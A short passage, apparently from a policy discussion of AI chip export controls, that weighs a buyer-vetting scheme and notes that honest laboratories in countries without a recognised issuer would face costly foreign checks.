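This combination would spare most small users and keep most names out of operators' records. But an honest laboratory that needed a thousand chips and had no recognised issuer in its country would have to find a foreign issuer willing to check it, and might not be able to afford the fee.
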